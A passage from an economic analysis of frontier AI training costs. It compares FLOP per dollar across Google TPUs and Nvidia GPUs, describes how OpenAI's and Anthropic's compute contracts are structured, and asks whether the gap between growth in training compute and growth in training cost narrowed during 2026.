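| Discount from the GPU price | 51% | 48% | 51% | 57% |

The discount in the last row is close to half for every TPU version, largely because the method scales each TPU's manufacturing cost from the same H100 and assumes the same rate of progress throughout. If Google's real discount had grown from 20% to 70%, these estimates would hardly show it. They are therefore useful for estimating what happens when TPUs spread, but provide very little evidence about whether Google's advantage grew.

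### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, shows how much the assumed price matters. Epoch estimates that training it took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $30 million. That is more than twice GPT-4's training compute for three quarters of the cost, or 3.2 times as many FLOP per dollar.

Most of that difference comes from the price of the chips. Gemini Ultra was trained on TPU v4s, which are slightly slower than GPT-4's A100s, but the estimates use a price of $5,200 for a TPU v4 and $15,000 for an A100. At those prices, Google gets about 2.6 times as much peak speed per dollar. If a TPU v4 instead cost $12,100, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $65 million, and its advantage in FLOP per dollar would fall from 3.2 to about 1.4. At $2,200 per chip, the run would have cost about $15 million.

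Gemini Ultra may not have been cheaper than GPT-4. With the error range given earlier for TPU-trained models, Gemini Ultra's cost could be from $6 million to $150 million, which covers nearly all of GPT-4's range.

Google's PaLM, from April 2022, also trained on TPU v4s, so comparing it with Gemini Ultra keeps the chip constant. Gemini Ultra's training got about twice as many FLOP per dollar as PaLM's. The depreciation formula accounts for a factor of 1.7, because the chips were 20 months older for Gemini Ultra. The estimates use the same chip price for both models, so none of the difference comes from a deeper discount.

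### Newer in-house chips

More recent estimates show a larger advantage. Epoch AI gives these figures for computing power per dollar at the end of 2025, relative to an H100:

| Chip | Designer | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 |

Google lists the TPU v6e at 918 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, almost as fast as an H100. The ratio of 5.88 therefore implies that Google pays about $4,000 for a chip comparable to one that sells for $26,000.

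But the $26,000 includes Nvidia's margin, while Epoch's prices for Google's and Amazon's chips cover only what those companies pay their suppliers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. The price includes Broadcom's profit but leaves out the cost of Google's own design work. Epoch notes that this makes in-house chips look better than they would to an outside buyer.

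Design is mostly a fixed cost, so the design cost per chip falls as volume rises. Suppose Google spent $1 billion a year designing TPUs. Spread over 500,000 chips a year, that would add $2,000 to the cost of each, or half the purchase price. Spread over 3 million chips, it would add only about $330. Rising volume is therefore one way the advantage of an in-house chip can grow over time.

A fairer comparison uses what each chip costs to produce. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture. At that price, it would score 4.9 on Epoch's scale. The TPU v6e scores 5.88, which is 20% higher, but it is two years newer, and chips normally improve by more than 20% in two years. On these rough figures, Google saves money mainly by not paying Nvidia's margin, and there is little sign that its chips need less silicon, memory or labor for the same computing power.

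Avoiding Nvidia's margin lowers Google's own costs, but for the economy as a whole it mostly moves profit from Nvidia to Google. The real cost of training falls only if a chip takes fewer resources to make and run.

In-house chips have also had little effect on the growth of computing power per dollar across the industry. In spring 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for 9% of spending on AI chips but 24% of the computing power sold, which raised the average computing power per dollar by about 20%. By the end of the year, they had fallen to 5% of spending and 11% of computing power, and raised the average by only 7%. Some of that decline came from a switch to the newer TPU v7, which Epoch groups with other chips.

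### OpenAI and Microsoft

Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that OpenAI's own capital spending was just $46 million in one quarter.

A cloud provider that has invested in a developer has a reason to charge it less than the market price, because the provider benefits if the developer succeeds. If OpenAI paid $1 per A100-hour for GPT-4, as the leaked account assumed, instead of the market price of $1.50, it saved about $28 million. But Microsoft would have used the same chips and electricity, and it would have given up $28 million that another customer might have paid.

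Microsoft also receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, under an agreement described in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). A successful developer can pay more under a low chip price plus a share of revenue than under a high chip price alone. The hourly rate is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI pays in total, even if the reported figure is correct.

In newer deals, the chip seller also invests. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. If OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on Nvidia chips, the chips would cost Nvidia about $7.5 billion to produce at its usual margin. Nvidia would in effect exchange chips for shares at a rate favorable to itself, while OpenAI would still pay full price for each chip.

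### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic's contracts are better documented, because the company published many of their terms when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, summarizes the main ones, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum payments as updated in November:

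| Supplier | Minimum spending | Until | Investment terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Bought about $10 billion of shares in 2026; up to $20 billion more, partly tied to revenue targets |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Bought about $5 billion of shares in 2026; up to $15 billion more, tied to computing capacity |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Also a shareholder |

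Amazon described its additional investment as up to $20 billion when it announced the deal, $5 billion more than the agreement that Zinner describes.

None of these terms is a discount. An investor that buys shares at a fair price gets equal value in return, and Anthropic still has to pay for its computing capacity. Amazon's filings list $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Even if the whole sum were a rebate, it would be only 16% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend.

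Minimum payments can raise the cost of a chip-hour. Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity, so if it used only 80% of what it had paid for, each chip-hour it used would cost 25% more.

The contracts may still include discounts, but outsiders can't see them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the prices for groups of chips. The suppliers' accounts don't show discounts either, because they include the Anthropic contracts only in larger totals (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

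A low chip price would be hard to interpret because Anthropic and the cloud companies also make other payments to each other. Anthropic pays the cloud companies a fee when it sells its models through them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that this fee applies to nearly half of Anthropic's sales. Amazon could offer cheap chips and recover the money through higher fees. It can also collect repayment of some of its older loans to Anthropic by deducting the amount from what it owes Anthropic under other agreements.

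Anthropic's strategic partners have limited formal power as shareholders to demand favorable terms. They mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But they are also suppliers and competitors, and they don't have to offer Anthropic a discount when their chips are scarce. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first.

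### In-house chips for outside customers

Other developers now also train models on Google's and Amazon's chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and calls Amazon its main training partner. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, with Broadcom supplying the infrastructure. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

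Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so TPUs were probably gaining share quickly.

But outside customers don't get these chips at Google's cost. If they rent them, the price includes both Google's and Broadcom's profit. If they get them directly from Broadcom, they avoid the cloud provider's margin but have to arrange financing and data center space. Anthropic has started doing this through equipment leases, and expects "long-term economic advantages" from more control over its own data centers.

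Financing costs offset part of the saving. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments as notes, a form of debt, at 9% annual interest. Interest compounds quarterly, so a $100 million payment deferred for three years grows to about $131 million. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* also reports a separate $35 billion of financing, arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for a first gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic.

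Even so, the spread of custom chips could contribute to the gap in the next few years. Suppose these chips provide twice as many FLOP per dollar as GPUs, as TPUs did in the most recent group of models, and their share of frontier models rises from a fifth to a half over three years. Average FLOP per dollar, measured on a logarithmic scale as in a trend line, would then grow about 7% a year faster. If half of the advantage went to outside customers' suppliers and lenders, leaving those customers with only 1.5 times as many FLOP per dollar, the boost would be about 4% a year. In either case, the boost would end once the share stopped rising.

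## Whether the gap is narrowing

The latest growth rates suggest that the gap has shrunk. Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 gives growth of 5 times a year for training compute and 3.5 times a year for training cost, which makes the gap:

5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43

The earlier estimates put annual growth at a factor of 4.2 for training compute and 2.4 for cost, so computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.75 a year. The newer estimates give 1.43. In orders of magnitude, the gap between compute growth and cost growth fell from 0.24 to 0.16 a year, because the estimate of cost growth rose by 0.16 and the estimate of compute growth by only 0.08. After five years, a dollar buys 6 times as much computation at 1.43 and 16 times as much at 1.75.

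### Where the 3.5 comes from

The dashboard's compute rate covers frontier language models since 2020. The dashboard gives no period, sample or uncertainty interval for its cost rate, although *Sovereign by necessity?* dates that rate from 2020. Epoch AI's separate page on training costs still gives growth of 2.4 times a year, which is the rate for the ten largest models of any kind since 2016.

The cost table on that page makes it possible to check whether the choice of models explains the difference. It includes 29 language models from 2020 or later that were among the five largest in the table when they came out. Trend lines fitted to them give:

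| Release dates | Models | Compute growth per year | Cost growth per year | Growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to December 2023 | 23 | 4.8× | 3.7× | 1.3× |
| January 2020 to July 2025 | 29 | 4.9× | 3.9× | 1.2× |

The compute rates nearly match the dashboard's 5, and the cost rates are much closer to 3.5 than to 2.4. But the cost of these models was already growing by a factor of 3.7 a year by the end of 2023, when the data behind the 2.4 figure ends. The higher cost rate therefore comes mostly from counting only large language models since 2020, not from costs speeding up after 2023. Epoch may have selected its models differently, but a change of sample is enough to explain most of the gap's narrowing from 1.75 to 1.43.

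For large language models, then, the gap seems to have been fairly small all along. The 90% interval for the 1.2 in the table runs from about 1.05 to 1.45. Google's FLAN 137B pulls the estimate down a little, because its listed cost implies 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, five times as much as any other model in the sample. Without it, the growth in FLOP per dollar is about 1.3 for both periods.

The two headline gaps, 1.75 and 1.43, are also too uncertain to tell apart. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for compute growth. If the cost growth rate of 3.5 is about as uncertain as the earlier 2.4, the interval for the gap of 1.43 is roughly 1.1 to 1.9, which overlaps the interval of 1.35 to 2.3 for the gap of 1.75.

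### Four training runs

A trend line fitted to several years can miss a recent change. Four well-known models from Epoch AI's table give a more direct view:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar | Growth per year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.55× |
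| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.31× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.33× |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, FLOP per dollar rose 3.4-fold in 2.8 years. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 it rose 1.9-fold in 2.3 years. The yearly rates are:

3.4^(1 ÷ 2.8) = 1.55

1.9^(1 ÷ 2.3) = 1.32

Rounding alone could have produced this apparent slowdown. Epoch rounds costs to one significant digit, so GPT-3's $2 million could be anything from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, and Grok 4's $500 million anything from $450 million to $550 million. If GPT-3 cost $1.5 million, GPT-4 $40 million and Grok 4 $450 million, FLOP per dollar would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year in both periods.

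Underestimating GPT-4's cost would have the same effect. GPT-4 ends one period and starts the other, so if its cost is too low, FLOP per dollar appears to grow faster in the first period and slower in the second. If GPT-4 had cost $49 million instead of $40 million, the growth rate would be 1.44 in both periods. The 90% range for its true cost is far wider than that $9 million difference, from $12 million to $160 million.

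If the slowdown is real, it may be because developers used up an easy gain in utilization while chips kept improving at the same pace. GPT-3's training used about 20% of its chips' peak speed and GPT-4's about 33%, which accounts for a factor of 1.6 out of the 3.4-fold rise in FLOP per dollar between them. Without that gain, FLOP per dollar would have grown 1.3-fold a year over that period, the same rate as afterwards.

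The growth after Llama 3.1 is doubtful for another reason. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, and xAI trained Grok 4 mostly on H100s and H200s. Under the standard cost method, depreciation alone raises a given chip's FLOP per dollar by 38% a year. That is more than the whole increase between the two models.

The pattern is similar when all the large language models are included instead of four. Excluding FLAN, FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year for models released from 2020 to 2022 and by a factor of 1.2 a year for those released from 2023 to July 2025. The 90% intervals are about 1.1 to 2.1 and 0.8 to 1.8, so these data are compatible with a clear slowdown, no change or a modest acceleration.

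### The missing Blackwell runs

None of these models had much chance to benefit from Blackwell chips, which roughly doubled the computing power a dollar of new chips buys. Anyone who thinks the gap is not narrowing can reasonably argue that the data stop too early.

The cost data stop at Grok 4, from July 2025, which is also the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive known run in Epoch's database up to July 2026, and it still costs only about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges in a note on training compute that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then without publishing what it took to train them.

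Even the fivefold growth in compute is therefore an extrapolation for 2026. Extending that growth from Grok 4 implies a training run of about 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Such a run is possible, but at 40% utilization the whole site would need about 90 days to perform nearly that much computation, 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

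Usable figures are available for a smaller run from 2026, Reflection's Beam, which was pretrained on GB300s and took 3.2 million chip-hours for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $42,000 per chip in a complete rack, plus networking and energy, the standard method gives a cost per chip-hour of about $2.00 for new chips and $1.50 for year-old ones. At those rates, Beam's pretraining cost between $5 million and $7 million, which works out to 5 to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

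That is about the same as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 achieved on much older chips. Beam used only 11 to 13% of its chips' peak speed over the whole run, depending on whether the peak is for the rack version of the chip or the slightly slower standalone version. If it had matched Llama 3.1's 41%, it would have achieved at least 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, well above Grok 4's 1.0 × 10¹⁸. Blackwell can deliver the expected jump, but a developer that uses the chips poorly can lose all of it. Beam is also far below frontier size, and larger developers probably do better.

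The standard method might not show a jump in FLOP per dollar even for a well-run frontier model. It values a two-year-old H100 at 52% of its launch price, which multiplies the FLOP per dollar of H100 hardware by 1.9. A new GB200, which arrived about two years after the H100, offers 2.0 times the H100's launch price-performance, so switching from old H100s to new GB200s would raise estimated FLOP per dollar by only about 5%. Because the method spreads each new generation's gain over the preceding years, a jump in chip sales data need not appear in training costs.

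### Rental prices in 2026

The assumption that old chips steadily lose value failed in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Demand then exceeded supply, and by May 2026 the price of a GPU-hour was about 30% higher than at the start of the year. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

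EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of actual H100 rental transactions in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price, from 36 listings, at $3.53. According to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price.

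Newer chips cost even more to rent. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits but cost about 3.5 times as much to rent, so it provided about a third less computation per dollar. Training in FP4 would make up most of that difference. The prices come from different measures taken six weeks apart, so the comparison is rough.

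These rents are far above what the standard method gives for the same chips:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Estimated amortized cost per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 | $1.50 | $0.70 | 2.1 |
| H100, October 2026 | $2.74 | $0.52 | 5.3 |
| B200, November 2026 | $9.52 | $1.23 | 7.7 |

The last two estimates use typical server prices and treat the H100 as four years old and the B200 as two. Up to 2023, renting cost about twice as much as owning. That ratio hardly changed, so both methods found the same growth in cost. The methods now disagree, because the amortized cost of training on an H100 falls every year, while the cost of renting one rose in 2026. A 30% increase in rent means 23% fewer FLOP per dollar for the same run on the same chips.

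Each measure is partly right. A company that bought H100s in 2023 doesn't pay more for them when rents go up. But it could now rent them out for $2.74 an hour, and it gives up that income by training on them, which the low amortized figure leaves out.

High rents may last for some time, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If supply then catches up, rents should fall and FLOP per dollar should recover, so the 2026 increase may be temporary.

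### Memory and the price of new chips

Chip production also became more expensive. Prices for ordinary memory and for the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research finding cited in the AI Weekly Brief newsletter. A May entry in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024.

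If memory doubled from $15 to $30 per gigabyte and Nvidia kept its 75% margin, the price of a $42,000 chip would rise by $16,000. Speed per dollar would then fall by 28%, roughly cancelling a year of normal improvement. If Nvidia absorbed the extra cost instead, its margin would fall to about 65% and speed per dollar wouldn't change.

Nvidia seems to be passing on at least part of the increase. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that the company revised its pricing for fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027, because of rising costs. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue. Its effect on training costs depends on how much its speed has risen relative to its price, and higher memory costs reduce the gain in speed per dollar.

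### Anthropic's short-term contracts

Anthropic's accounts show that at least one frontier developer has been paying high rents for computing. The company attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

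The sum is about half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure, which You puts at nearly $10 billion, so about half of that spending seems to have gone to short-term contracts. The company had spent $8.945 billion in the whole first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much more it pays. The effect on its average price can still be worked out for different premiums:

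| Short-term price, relative to long-term | Computing that $10 billion buys, at long-term prices | Increase in average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | $9.0 billion | 11% |
| 1.5× | $8.3 billion | 20% |
| 2× | $7.5 billion | 33% |

If short-term contracts cost twice as much as long-term ones for the same compute, a company that moved from only long-term contracts to spending equally on both would lose a full year of improvement in compute per dollar, at a rate of 1.3 times a year.

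In one 2026 deal, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI notes that this may include a large premium. At the October market price of $2.74 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 625,000 H100s for a year, so Anthropic paid that price only if its part of Colossus 2 had about 325,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than all of Colossus 1.

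The premium Anthropic pays for short-term computing should shrink. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity in its own dedicated data centers as they open. Anthropic doesn't say how it divides the short-term capacity between training and customers. If it trains on long-term capacity and uses short-term capacity to meet sudden customer demand, the cost of its training runs may hardly have changed.

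### What OpenAI and Anthropic get for their money

Spending on all computing is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI, according to You. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in one quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a company's computing power has grown faster than its spending, the company is getting more computation per dollar.

OpenAI provides the better test because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses. That capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. Because its chips also became more efficient, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit speed with the H100's.

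Spending covers a whole year, while the capacity figures are for the end of a year. If capacity grew exponentially in between, the average for the year is:

average capacity = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

With 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, the calculation gives:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $50 billion |
| Capacity at year-end (H100-equivalents) | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 7 million |
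| Average capacity during the year | 214,000 | 900,000 | 3.8 million |
| Cost per H100-equivalent-hour | $3.64 | $2.07 | $1.51 |
| Growth in computing power per dollar | | 1.76× | 1.37× |

The 2026 column combines OpenAI's spending plan with third-party forecasts that imply another fourfold rise in computing power, both from Epoch AI.

The figures for 2025 point to a wide gap. OpenAI got about 75% more computing power per dollar than in 2024, which fits the arrival of Blackwell. But $3.64 an hour is well above the 2024 market price of an H100, so OpenAI's spending probably included more than chips, or its capacity was larger than estimated. A second Epoch AI estimate, based on spending, puts capacity at 506,000 at the end of 2024, which lowers the increase to about 65%. Combining the extremes of the 90% intervals for the two year-end capacities gives a range of 40% to 120%.

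The forecasts for 2026 imply that FLOP per dollar will grow by a factor of 1.37, close to the long-run improvement in chips. The gap would then be narrower than in 2025, but this depends on forecast capacity that may not be ready in time. The calculation also uses peak capacity, so if OpenAI's utilization fell, perhaps because reinforcement learning took a larger share of its chips, FLOP per dollar grew more slowly than these figures suggest.

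Anthropic's figures are less useful here. Its spending rose from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, while its estimated capacity rose from 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million. The apparent large gain in capacity per dollar partly reflects an assumption, because Epoch AI calculated the 2024 capacity from Anthropic's spending and an assumed price of $1.95 an hour. The 2025 capacity figure relies mainly on an OpenAI memo estimating Anthropic's capacity.

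### Why company spending differs from the cost of a run

It is tempting to compare spending growth of 3 or 4 times a year with the 2.4 for training runs and conclude that runs have become much more expensive. A company's total covers a great deal besides its largest run:

cost of the largest run = total spending × share for research × share of research for final runs × largest run's share of those

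According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Of Anthropic's $6.8 billion for 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to research and training and $2.7 billion to serving customers. Final runs, which are part of research, accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

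Suppose total spending triples in a year while the share for research falls from 50% to 40%. If the other shares stay the same, the cost of the largest run grows 2.4 times (3 × 0.8). Spending growth of 3 times a year is therefore compatible with the original estimate of cost growth. It would also be compatible with cost growth of 3.5 times a year if final runs took a growing share of research spending.

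Company totals also include cloud providers' profit, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay rent, whereas the 2.4 figure is based on hardware value and energy. When rents rise faster than chip prices, as they did in 2026, spending goes up even if the company uses no more chips.

### The cost of sustaining fivefold growth

A narrower gap makes further growth in training compute more expensive. To keep compute growing 5 times a year, cost has to grow by 5 divided by the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar. The table starts from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025:

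| Growth in FLOP per dollar | Cost growth needed per year | Largest run in mid-2028 | Largest run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 3.8× | $28 billion | $420 billion |
| 1.5× | 3.3× | $19 billion | $210 billion |
| 1.75× | 2.9× | $12 billion | $95 billion |

Lowering the figure from 1.75 to 1.3 more than doubles the cost after three years and more than quadruples it after five. Buying the hardware would cost far more than these amortized figures, since acquisition has typically cost 10 to 100 times as much.

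Developers could instead let compute grow more slowly. If they increase spending on the largest run by 3.5 times a year, compute grows 4.6 times a year with a gap of 1.3 and 6.1 times with a gap of 1.75. If they increase spending at the older rate of 2.4 times a year, compute grows 3.1 and 4.2 times a year, respectively.

The supply of chips also limits growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that if their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on total investment in AI chips and data centers, which was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The largest cloud companies have been investing about 70% more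 each year. At that pace, computing power grows about 2.2 times a year if each dollar buys 1.3 times as much as the year before, and about 3 times a year even if each dollar buys 1.75 times as much.
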